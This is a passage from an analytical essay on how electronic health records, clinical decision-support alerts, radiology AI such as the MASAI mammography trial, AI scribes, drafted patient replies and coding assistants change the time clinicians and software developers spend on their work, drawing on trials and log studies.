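These add up to 47 minutes, so time on other activities must have fallen by about 19.

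Messages that patients sent through the online portal to ask for medical advice rose by 5.4 per eight scheduled hours, or 55.5 percent. Phone calls from patients fell by only 10.5 percent, but they started from a much higher base, so the drop of 2.8 calls offset about half of the added messages. Together, calls and advice requests rose by only about 7 percent, while inbox time rose by 24 percent. Part of the gap comes from other inbox messages, such as 2.3 more requests for prescription refills. The rest may be because each message takes longer to deal with. Arndt suspects that more complex messages from patients also explain some of the growth in ordering.

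Cancer specialists had a larger increase. *National trends in oncology specialists' EHR inbox work, 2019-2022* (Holmgren, Apathy and colleagues, 2025) uses logs from 15,653 oncology physicians and 43 million visits. Weekly EHR time rose from 400 minutes in 2019 to 465 in 2022, or 16.2 percent, and time outside clinic hours rose by 12.1 percent. Messages from patients rose by 34 percent, but only from 10.0 a week to 13.4. Messages of all kinds rose from 127 to 152, so most of the new messages were from colleagues or were automatic notices such as test results.

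With the number of visits and the type of practice held constant, oncologists' EHR time still rose by 49.5 minutes a week, about three quarters of the raw increase. The inbox accounts for only 10.9 of those minutes. Messages may also add work elsewhere in the record, because a doctor often has to read the chart and place an order before answering, but that time is logged under other categories.

The rise also occurred in Canada. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* reports that 71 specialists at a teaching hospital in Edmonton spent between 24 and 40 minutes a day on the record in the evening, depending on the group. That time rose from 2019, when the hospital installed the system, until 2022. As at the eye clinic, the time did not fall as the specialists gained experience with the software. All of these series end in 2022 or early 2023,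 even those published more recently, so they do not show whether the growth has continued.

### How much of the time comes from the software

A doctor who spends six hours in the EHR would have spent some of that time on the same duties without it, writing some kind of note on paper, returning calls and signing prescriptions. The observers and logs recorded what people did on a computer, which cannot show how long the same duties would take without one. Those duties also changed. Insurers began to tie doctors' pay to quality measures such as vaccination and mammography rates, which someone has to record. The pandemic then moved many visits online and got patients used to writing to their doctors.

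Two Boston studies give a rough idea of how much besides the software has changed. Pizziferri and colleagues recorded about five minutes of computer work per patient in clinic sessions after the EHR arrived. *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records by Primary Care Physicians* found that the median primary care physician spent 36 minutes in the EHR per visit in 2021. The newer figure includes work outside the clinic. But even if all 9.9 minutes of documentation in the earlier survey were added to the five, the old total would be less than half the new one. Both groups had an EHR, so the switch from paper cannot explain the difference. Newer software may be slower to use, and doctors now do more things with it.

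Remote visits may be one reason physicians spend more time in the electronic health record (EHR). *Differences in physician electronic health record use by telemedicine intensity* (Kim, Thombley and colleagues, 2025) compared the same physicians across weeks with different amounts of telemedicine at two academic centers, in St. Louis and San Francisco. In weeks with only remote visits, physicians spent more time in the EHR than in weeks with only in-person visits. The difference per eight scheduled hours was 3.2 hours in St. Louis and 1.4 hours in San Francisco.

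Those effects are large, but they explain only part of the growth. From the year before the pandemic to the year starting in March 2021, EHR time per eight scheduled hours rose by 1.1 hours in St. Louis and 1.8 in San Francisco. Fully remote days made up 3.3 percent of working days in St. Louis and 31.5 percent in San Francisco. Multiplying each share by its effect gives about 0.1 hours in St. Louis, roughly a tenth of the rise there, and 0.4 hours in San Francisco, roughly a quarter. Days that mixed remote and in-person visits could add to telemedicine's contribution. But doctors placed fewer orders on fully remote days, so telemedicine is a poor explanation for the jump in ordering time in Wisconsin.

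American insurers pay more for an office visit that a doctor documents as complex. For years, doctors had to justify the level they billed partly by recording a medical history and physical examination in set detail. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) dropped that requirement on January 1, 2021. If the rule had caused much of the documentation burden, notes should have become noticeably quicker to write.

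Physicians spent slightly less time on documentation after the change by the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare*, tracked 18,392 physicians who used software from Cerner, Epic's main rival. A year after the change, documentation time per visit was down by 16 seconds in internal medicine, 14 in family medicine, 13 in cardiology and 7 in orthopedics. It had already been falling gradually before the change. An earlier study of Epic users also found a small reduction, and CMS had predicted a reduction of only 19 seconds.

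For a family doctor with 48 visits a week, 14 seconds a visit comes to 11 minutes a week. Average weekly visits also rose over that year, from 44 to 48.5, as patients returned to clinics. Multiplying the averages suggests that a family doctor's total documentation time rose from about 250 minutes a week to 263, even though each note took less time.

Doctors reported a greater change than the logs recorded. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), which had trained its staff on the new rules. Of these, 84 percent reported spending less time and effort on the review of systems, a checklist of symptoms, and 41 percent reported the same for the history and examination. In the logs, the typical time per visit fell from 31.6 minutes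 to 30.4, a drop of borderline statistical significance, and the doctors who felt the most relief were not the ones whose time had fallen most. Effort may have fallen more than time. Some doctors may also have put the saved time into other parts of the note, since 27 percent said they were spending more on their assessment and plan.

These results rule out a quick gain from relaxing this one rule, but they are weaker evidence about regulation in general. Removing a rule after 25 years is different from never having had it, and doctors who learned to write notes under the old rules, using templates designed for those rules, may keep writing the same notes out of habit. Quality reporting and insurers' demands for advance approval of treatments also did not change.

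Comparing clinicians who use EHRs in different countries captures more of these influences at once. Holmgren and other researchers made this comparison using logs from 348 US health systems and 23 abroad. The table combines their totals with the breakdown in ACEP Now's *U.S. Clinicians Spend More Time with EHR than Counterparts in Other Countries*.

| Minutes per day | United States | Other countries | Difference |
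|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Reading charts | 17.6 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
| Total EHR time | 90.2 | 59.1 | 31.1 |

American clinicians spent about 50 percent more time in the electronic health record (EHR) than clinicians in other countries. Orders and messages account for almost 60 percent of the difference, and notes for a third. Americans received 33.8 messages a day, compared with 12.8 elsewhere. Something about the American setting therefore seems to account for up to a third of American clinicians' EHR time. That may not be billing, because the comparison includes few foreign health systems, and they may also differ in staffing and in how many patients each clinician sees.

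Evidence from the veterans' clinics also suggests that billing doesn't account for most of the time clinicians spend on the EHR. Deeds and colleagues saw clinicians do coding or billing between visits in fewer than eight of 39 sessions, yet the EHR took up around two fifths of session time, about as much as in the national logs.

The evidence fits two separate effects. Moving a note from paper to a screen seems to add something like a tenth to a fifth to a physician's documentation time, although the studies behind that range are small and mostly old. The growth since then is larger and comes mainly from orders, messages and reading, which now reach the doctor through the same screen. In the hours identity, the first effect is an increase in minutes per unit, and the second is largely an increase in the number of units. Better software could reverse the first effect but might well worsen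 the second, because making messages easier to send could lead people to send more of them.

### Who does the typing

If the EHR added to doctors' work partly by moving clerical tasks to them, giving those tasks to other staff should reduce doctors' hours. UCSF's *Nation's First Large-Scale Study Evaluates Impact of Team-Based Documentation* (2024) describes a test of this by health services researchers Nate Apathy, Jay Holmgren and Dori Cross. They used logs from 18,265 physicians to compare changes among those who began to get help with their notes and those who didn't. The help came from scribes, in the room or listening remotely, or from other staff who wrote part of the note.

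Physicians who got help with documentation saw 6.0 percent more patients a week, and their EHR time fell by 4.1 percent. Nelson adds, in *Team-based EHR documentation cuts physician EHR time*, that 1,024 physicians adopted the practice and that their documentation time fell by 9.1 percent. After 20 weeks, weekly visits were up 10.8 percent and weekly documentation time was down 16.2 percent, so documentation time per visit had fallen by about a quarter. The saving grew as physicians gained experience with team-based documentation, which did not happen with the EHR itself.

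The average hides a large difference between physicians. Only those who had others write more than 40 percent of the text saved any time. They spent 21 percent less time on notes, about an hour a week, and 10 percent less time in the EHR outside scheduled hours. Physicians who delegated less saved no time but took on a similar number of extra patients, so they probably ended up with more work. Reading and completing somebody else's half-finished note may not be much faster for a doctor than writing the whole note.

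The logs record only the doctor's hours, not the scribe's, so whether the clinic gains financially depends on the scribe's wage and the revenue from extra visits. An AI scribe does the typing without a second salary, but Rotenstein and colleagues found that AI scribes reduced documentation time by about 10 percent, similar to the average reduction from human help.

*The Impact of Team-Based Ordering Workflows on Ambulatory Physician EHR Time* (Apathy, Yan and Holmgren, 2025) compared 115 physicians whose staff began preparing orders for them to sign with 3,115 who had no such help. Neither time spent on orders nor total EHR time per visit changed significantly, but orders per visit rose by 26.8 percent and visits per week by 22.3 percent.

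In the unadjusted averages, EHR time per visit fell from 17.5 minutes to 16.0, while visits rose from 33 a week to 39. Multiplying them gives an increase in weekly EHR work of 9 percent, from about 9.6 hours to 10.5. If the help with orders caused the extra visits, the rebound was large enough to cancel the saving. But it seems very unlikely that help with 17 percent of orders, the average among these physicians, could by itself produce a fifth more visits. Some of the practices may have hired an assistant because they were already expanding. Most were also small, and in the national data EHR time was clearly lower only where staff helped with at least a quarter of orders.

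### What the record gives in return

Clinicians who complain about the time EHRs take often still think they are better than paper records. The Boston physicians rated their new EHR above 4 out of 5 for its effects on quality, access to information and communication, but only 2.9 for its effect on workload. An electronic record is legible and can be open in the clinic, the hospital and the doctor's home at once, whereas a paper chart can be in only one place and may be misfiled. *Well, How Did We Get Here?*, a review of pediatric endocrinology, credits EHRs with tremendous gains in reliability, portability and legibility, and notes that the detail expected in documentation rose along with them. Standards for housework rose in a similar way, but insurers and employers set many of the standards for documentation.

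Easier access can also lighten the work. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* describes a trial in which clinicians rated their mental workload on a standard six-scale questionnaire. During ward rounds, the EHR scored better than paper on all six scales. The same review reports that workload increases where systems do not connect, because staff enter the same information twice or check several sources to verify it.

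*Association Between Electronic Health Record Time and Quality of Care Metrics in Primary Care* notes that researchers have linked wide adoption of EHRs to better information exchange and to safety. Among doctors who use EHRs, those who spend more time in them tend to score higher on quality of care, according to research cited in *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter Based on Patient and Clinical Factors*, but they also report more burnout. Careful doctors may both write more and treat patients better, so the link with quality does not prove that the extra time improves care.

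The benefit is sometimes easy to see. Arndt told Robeznieks that several times a week a patient uploads a 15-page report from a glucose monitor, and he reads it, adjusts the insulin dose and orders a follow-up test. Before the portal, that patient might have needed an appointment or waited months for the change. Measuring Arndt's output in visits leaves out this care, even though the log includes the time he spends on it.

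## Tests of decision software: order entry, alerts and image reading

Order entry and decision support are easier to test than a whole electronic health record (EHR), because a hospital can use them with some teams or patients and not others. In these tests, some programs doubled the time doctors spent on a task, while one cut the number of mammogram readings radiologists had to do by almost half.

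### Order entry

Three of the 23 timing studies published by early 2004 looked specifically at order entry. In all three, doctors spent more time per shift writing orders on a computer than on paper, with increases of 98 to 329 percent. The table converts the results to minutes in a ten-hour shift.

| Study | Paper | Order entry | Added minutes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 trial | 26 | 59 | 33 | 131% |
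| 1994 study, first group | 32 | 63 | 31 | 98% |
| 1994 study, second group | 38 | 93 | 55 | 142% |
| 2001 study | 13 | 54 | 41 | 329% |

The studies differ less in minutes than in percentages. The 2001 study has the largest percentage mainly because its interns spent so little time on paper orders. The software saved those interns about 2 percent of their time elsewhere, so the net loss was about 5 percent of their day, or half an hour. Nurses and pharmacists spent less time on orders than before.

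*Physician Inpatient Order Writing on Microcomputer Workstations* (Tierney, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports a randomized trial at an urban public hospital, covering 5,219 patients and the 68 teams of doctors and medical students who cared for them. Some teams wrote all their orders on workstations linked to the hospital's medical records, and the others used paper. Interns with workstations spent 33 more minutes writing orders in a ten-hour day, or 5.5 minutes per patient. But charges for their teams' patients were $6,077 per admission, which was $887, or 12.7 percent, less than the $6,964 for the other teams' patients. The hospital's own costs were lower by a similar proportion.

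The interns' extra time was small compared with this saving, since it would have come to 55 minutes even for a patient who stayed ten days. The researchers estimated that the hospital's medicine service would save more than $3 million a year. Interns are salaried, so the hospital could keep the saving without paying for the added half hour, which the interns had to take from their other work or their evenings.

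The saving probably came from the information the workstations displayed about tests and drugs, rather than from the typing itself. Charges for tests fell by 12.5 percent and for drugs by 15.3 percent, which suggests that doctors ordered less or chose cheaper items. If so, a version that was quicker to use might have saved as much money while taking less of their time.

These results come from one hospital in 1990 and 1991, and its savings may not be typical. *The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care*, an overview of earlier reviews, found only weak evidence that order entry affects the efficiency of whole organizations. Workload rose for some providers and fell for others.

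### Alerts

Dangerous orders are rare, so most decision-support warnings about them are false, even when the software is fairly accurate.

Suppose doctors write 10,000 orders, of which 50 would harm the patient. The software catches 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 995 of the 9,950 safe orders. It is right about 90 percent of both the harmful orders and the safe ones, but only 45 of its 1,040 alerts are correct, or 4.3 percent. In general:

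**share of alerts that are correct = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]**

Here *p* is the share of orders that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful orders the software catches, and *f* is the share of safe orders it wrongly flags. Catching all 50 harmful orders would raise the share of correct alerts to only 4.8 percent. For half the alerts to be correct, the software would have to cut false alerts from 995 to 45.

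If each alert takes 20 seconds to read and dismiss or act on, the 1,040 alerts take about 5.8 hours, or just under eight minutes for each harmful order caught. That could easily be worthwhile if the harm is serious. But the time spent per harmful order caught varies widely between kinds of alert. For example, turning off the hospital's less serious warnings might remove 800 false alerts and five correct ones.

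| | All alerts | Serious alerts only |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,040 | 235 |
| Harmful orders caught | 45 | 40 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 4% | 17% |
| Time at 20 seconds each | 5.8 hours | 1.3 hours |

The serious alerts take about two minutes of doctors' time for each problem they catch, while the others take 54 minutes and prevent milder harm. The calculation assumes that doctors read every alert carefully, which becomes less likely as false alerts increase.

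In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. Even careful doctors can have high override rates. In the example, a doctor who made no mistakes would override 96 percent of the alerts. But doctors who are nearly always right to dismiss an alert may start dismissing alerts without reading them.

Showing fewer or better-ranked alerts seems to help. In 2009 Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two academic hospitals that used the same drug-interaction warnings. One ranked the warnings by severity and displayed each level differently, while the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29 percent of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them and 10 percent at the other. The study was not randomized, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap.

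Doctors override fewer alerts when the condition is more common. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a program that checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, when a clinician already suspects one. When the program detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. Radiologists overrode 30 percent of these alerts in the first year and 12 percent by the second. They may have learned that the program was usually right or begun to defer to it, and the override rate alone doesn't show which. Some radiologists still overrode half of the alerts, while others accepted nearly all of them.

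### Software that adds something to read

The program for lung clots changes the order in which radiologists read scans, but they still read every one. Radiologists also still read mammograms themselves when they use computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software. They usually read the mammogram first, then turn on the software's marks and check each one.

CAD therefore adds a step. *CAD adds significantly to screening mammo interpretation times* reports early results from timing four experienced radiologists. Checking the marks lengthened the reading by an average of 23 seconds, or 19 percent, and changed the radiologist's conclusion in two of 104 cases. The full study, *Interpretation time of computer-aided detection at screening mammography* (2010), covered five radiologists and 267 mammograms. Another study, using mammograms on film, found an increase from 25 seconds to 45.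 The added time was almost the same in both studies, although the film readings were much shorter.

In *Screening mammograms* (2006), a study of 21,349 mammograms, radiologists found 105 cancers without CAD and another eight after using it. At 23 seconds each, checking the marks on that many mammograms would take about 136 hours, or 17 hours per additional cancer. CAD also led radiologists to call more women back for further tests, which added work not counted in the reading times.

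Changing when the marks appear can avoid the extra time. Interactive CAD shows its assessment of a spot only when the radiologist asks about it. In one test, radiologists took 84.7 seconds per case without interactive CAD and 85.9 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of cancers they detected rose from 25.1 percent without it to 34.8 percent with it.

Newer AI is more accurate than CAD, but accuracy alone doesn't make readings faster. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 227 radiologists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients. With each X-ray, the researchers showed the radiologist the patient's clinical history, an AI program's estimate of the probability of each abnormality, both, or neither. They judged the radiologists' answers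 against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy. The predictions also slowed the radiologists by 4 percent, or about seven seconds per patient. Most participants were paid by the case, so they had a reason to work faster if the AI made that possible.

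The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Their estimates moved 18 percent closer to its predictions when they could see them. To find out why this did not help, Agarwal and colleagues modeled how radiologists combined the two sources, expressing each probability as odds (a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25):

**log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)**

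If a radiologist combined the information correctly, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, and the radiologist would count only what the AI added to their own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20 percent. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, which on its own makes disease four times as likely relative to no disease. The prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 20 percent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 30 percent. This helps explain why AI predictions made radiologists more accurate when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, but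 less accurate when they were uncertain.

The experiment measures how radiologists respond to an AI program they have just started using. Training or months of feedback might correct these errors, as the falling override rate for lung clots may indicate. The AI was an academic program from 2019 that analyzed only the X-ray. A better program could raise accuracy even if radiologists continued to give it too little weight, but they would still have to look at the image.

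Other tests suggest that software can speed up readings even when a person does all of them. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27 percent. But they also cite a hospital where, after nine months, AI for lung clots had not shortened the time to report results or the patient's wait.

Their own results are hard to interpret. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours while the number of scans rose by 16 percent, and each radiologist's monthly number of these scans rose from 5.3 to 10.4. But most of the 3.6 hours is not reading time, since it includes the wait for the scan and the queue. Ten scans a month are also a small part of a radiologist's job. Because the number per radiologist nearly doubled while the total rose by only 16 percent, the hospitals may have assigned the scans to fewer people. Patient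 mortality was roughly unchanged, so there is no sign that the new arrangement harmed patients.

### Software that removes a reading

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can replace one of the readings. Even older CAD programs could do this. Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology* describes CADET II, a British study in which one reader using CAD found cancers at a similar rate to two readers. In clinics that already used only one reader, the same software had no second reading to replace and could only add work.

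The largest randomized test of replacing a radiologist's reading with AI is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which enrolled almost 106,000 women in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports its effects on workload. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the other group, an AI program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. The program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

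| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

With AI, radiologists did 44.2 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, with a negligible rise in false alarms. Two radiologists met to discuss difficult cases, and there were only 65 more of these meetings, so the work had not just moved there. Radiologists could still overrule the software. The researchers had told them to call back every woman whose mammogram the program labeled as extra-high risk, unless it was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 38.9 percent of these women.

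A reduction in the number of readings is not quite the same as a reduction in hours, because the remaining readings may take longer. If *r* is the share of readings removed and *g* is the proportional increase in time per remaining reading, then:

**change in reading time = (1 − r) × (1 + g) − 1**

With CAD, *r* was zero and *g* was 0.19, so reading time rose by 19 percent. If the AI in MASAI had slowed each remaining reading by the same proportion, reading time would still have fallen by 34 percent. Each remaining reading would have to take 79 percent longer to cancel the saving. Removing a step therefore tends to save time even when the software also adds something to check.

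The saving is a smaller share of the radiologists' whole job. At two minutes per reading, roughly the pace in the American CAD study, the 48,444 readings avoided would have taken about 1,600 hours. That is close to one full-time year, spread over a 20-month trial with 16 radiologists who also had other duties. The trial also found 76 more cancers, and the women who had them needed biopsies and treatment. Earlier treatment may save work later if it prevents more advanced cancers, but the number of readings doesn't include either the added work or any later saving.

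The main safety question was whether radiologists would miss more cancers with fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, including the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next scheduled one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase, which met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of 20 percent or more. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and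 73.8 percent without it, a statistically significant difference.

British studies have found similar savings, though with less direct tests. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes Google's study of past mammograms from about 45,600 women, in which AI replaced the second reader. When the rules called for another opinion, pairs of present-day radiologists saw the AI's output and made the final decision. The number of readings fell by an estimated 46 percent, but reading time fell by 36 to 44 percent because these joint decisions take longer than ordinary readings. The pairs also overruled the AI on 93 mammograms from women who had cancer, so people still had difficulty using AI predictions in the step left to them.

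A larger analysis in the same project covered 115,973 women. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* gives a smaller reduction in readings, 32 percent (from 288,616 to 195,983). The saving evidently depends on local rules as well as the software.

In Scotland, researchers evaluated AI in the routine screening of 10,889 women and compared 17 ways of using it. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026) reports 10.4 percent more cancers detected and a potential workload reduction of more than 30 percent. The best arrangement used AI to replace one reader and to recheck mammograms that people had cleared. Only the recheck ran live, so women benefited from it, but radiologists did not yet have fewer mammograms to read. According to Pulse+IT, the AI meant to reduce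 workload ran in the background, and the researchers simulated its effect.

### Liability for the missing step

The tests suggest that time savings depend heavily on whether an employer lets the software replace a human step. The software's accuracy matters mostly because it determines whether the employer can do this safely. Order entry fits this pattern too. It saved time in the pharmacy because staff no longer had to decipher handwriting, but doctors took longer to write their orders.

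Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a hospital should divide chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per case and the AI costs nothing. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Having a radiologist check the AI was rarely best, because it took as much time as reading without AI and did not improve accuracy on average. Yet hospitals use most such products this way. Agarwal and colleagues note that US regulators have generally approved them to support clinicians, and that full automation faces considerable legal obstacles.

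Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep the radiologist. A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for it, with or without AI, and so has good reason to read the whole image. Dismissing an alert that turns out to be correct may look worse in court than never having seen one. If nobody reads the image, a patient with a missed cancer would presumably sue the hospital or the software company. Suppose each reading costs $10 and a successful claim costs $500,000. One additional claim for every 50,000 readings removed would then cancel the saving.

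MASAI avoided most of this problem by removing only the second reader. A radiologist still read every mammogram and could answer for the result, and the screening program took responsibility for deciding that one reading was enough. Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. Even this limited change needs official approval in some countries. When the Scottish results came out in March 2026, the University of Glasgow noted that the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend AI for the national breast screening program.

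If later trials confirm that AI finds cancers that two radiologists miss, a screening program might face more legal claims for leaving AI out than for using it. That would encourage programs to adopt AI, but they could keep both radiologists and add AI, which would find more cancers without reducing the number of readings radiologists do.

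## Controlled trials of generative AI in clinics, software and offices

Generative AI, which writes text or code on request, usually produces a draft that an employee has to read and correct. It seldom removes a human step the way AI removed a second reading of mammograms in Sweden. Randomized trials can measure the net time saved, although most have followed one kind of worker for a few weeks or months.

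### AI scribes

Two randomized trials of AI scribes appeared in the journal NEJM AI in late 2025. The larger one, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025), assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months and covered about 72,000 visits. Compared with the usual way, Nabla cut the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5 percent. DAX cut it by 1.7 percent, which could be due to chance.

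The saving is small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that average time per note fell by 41 seconds with Nabla, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. It also fell by 18 seconds among physicians without a scribe, so Nabla accounts for about 23 seconds. For a doctor who writes 20 notes a day, that is less than eight minutes. A clinic that only compared its Nabla users before and after would have estimated almost twice that saving.

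Doctors used the AI scribes Nabla and DAX in 29.5 percent and 33.5 percent of visits, respectively. If Nabla had no effect on the other notes, it saved roughly 80 seconds, or about 30 percent, on each note it drafted. Wider use would raise the average saving across all notes, though perhaps not in proportion, since doctors probably turned the scribe on when they expected it to help. Doctors also reported that drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, so they could not safely skip reading the drafts.

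The other trial, by Afshar and colleagues in Wisconsin, found a larger saving. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, 66 practitioners started using a scribe at different times over 24 weeks, in random order. Time on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day, with a margin of error from 10 to 33 minutes. Work outside working hours fell by half an hour a day, but that result stopped being statistically significant when the researchers removed the top 3 percent of daily observations. Practitioners used the scribe for 38 percent of notes, only slightly more than at UCLA, so heavier use does not explain the larger saving.

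Both trials suggest that scribes reduce effort more reliably than they save time. Exhaustion fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale in the Wisconsin trial. At UCLA, DAX users rated their task load 40 points lower on a 400-point scale, although they spent about as long on their notes as physicians without a scribe. Composing a note from memory may be more tiring than correcting one. But the physicians knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may report feeling better for that reason alone.

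AI scribes can greatly reduce documentation time but barely shorten the visit. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, primary care providers spent 36.3 percent of a simulated visit on documentation without a scribe and 11.2 percent with one. They also had to review and edit the drafts, and the difference in visit length was not statistically significant.

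There is still little randomized evidence on AI scribes. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, cites the same two trials for scribes' effect on clinicians' well-being. The UCLA result for Nabla is close to that of Rotenstein and colleagues' observational study.

### Drafted replies to patients

Record software can also draft answers to patients' messages. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues tested this at the University of California San Diego in 2023 (*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 2024). They randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to receive drafts either immediately or three weeks later. Another 70 physicians, who had not volunteered, got no drafts. The main estimates combine all three groups, so the comparison was only partly randomized.

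A physician saw the patient's message with the draft, then clicked to start from the draft or a blank reply. The researchers counted time before the click as reading and time after it as replying. Drafts increased reading time by 21.8 percent and reply length by 17.9 percent, but did not significantly change replying time. Before the drafts arrived, the typical physician in the first group spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying. The drafts therefore added about six seconds of reading and removed perhaps four seconds of replying.

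Physicians often kept a draft's friendly opening and rewrote the medical advice. In one example, the draft told a patient with elbow pain to consider an X-ray. The physician cut the draft from 103 words to 59 and explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much.

A Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off in 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a teaching hospital. The times in the table are medians, so they do not add up exactly.

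| | Blank reply | Draft partly kept | Draft mostly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 390 | 227 | 302 |
| Seconds before starting | 34 | 53 | 54 |
| Seconds writing | 88 | 74 | 100 |
| Total seconds | 157 | 153 | 171 |
| Words sent | 34 | 54 | 37 |

When the AI draft was useful, clinicians wrote replies about 60 percent longer in roughly the same total time. But in more than half of the cases where they started from a draft, they threw most of it away after spending as long reading it as they would a good one. Clinicians chose how to answer each message, so harder messages may account for some of the differences.

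*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. Clinicians who had the drafts in their real inboxes used 12 to 36 percent of them, depending on the study. In a pilot with 162 clinicians, reading and writing times did not change, but ratings of task load and exhaustion improved, as they did with scribes. Some simulated tests reported efficiency gains, but these were based on participants' own impressions. In a simulated test in cancer care, about 7 percent of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, so doctors have good reason to read every draft.

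These studies used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models probably write better drafts, so clinicians would likely discard fewer, but they would still have to read each one.

### Software development

The first trials with programmers found large gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarizes two. In one, developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, finished a set JavaScript task 55.8 percent faster. In the other, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, the average gain was 26 percent. Most of that gain came from junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

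In a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes how 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

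The size of the slowdown depends on the method of averaging. Suppose AI lengthens a 10-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 90. The average change per task is a 20 percent increase, but total time falls by almost 5 percent. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalyzed METR's data and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 percent, depending on which effect one estimates. He also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 percent of the tasks. The range is wide because developers did each task only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way.

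The trial tested tools from February to June 2025, mainly a code editor called Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so it is best read as a historical result. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR started in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI (with a margin of error from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the 47 new ones took an estimated 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

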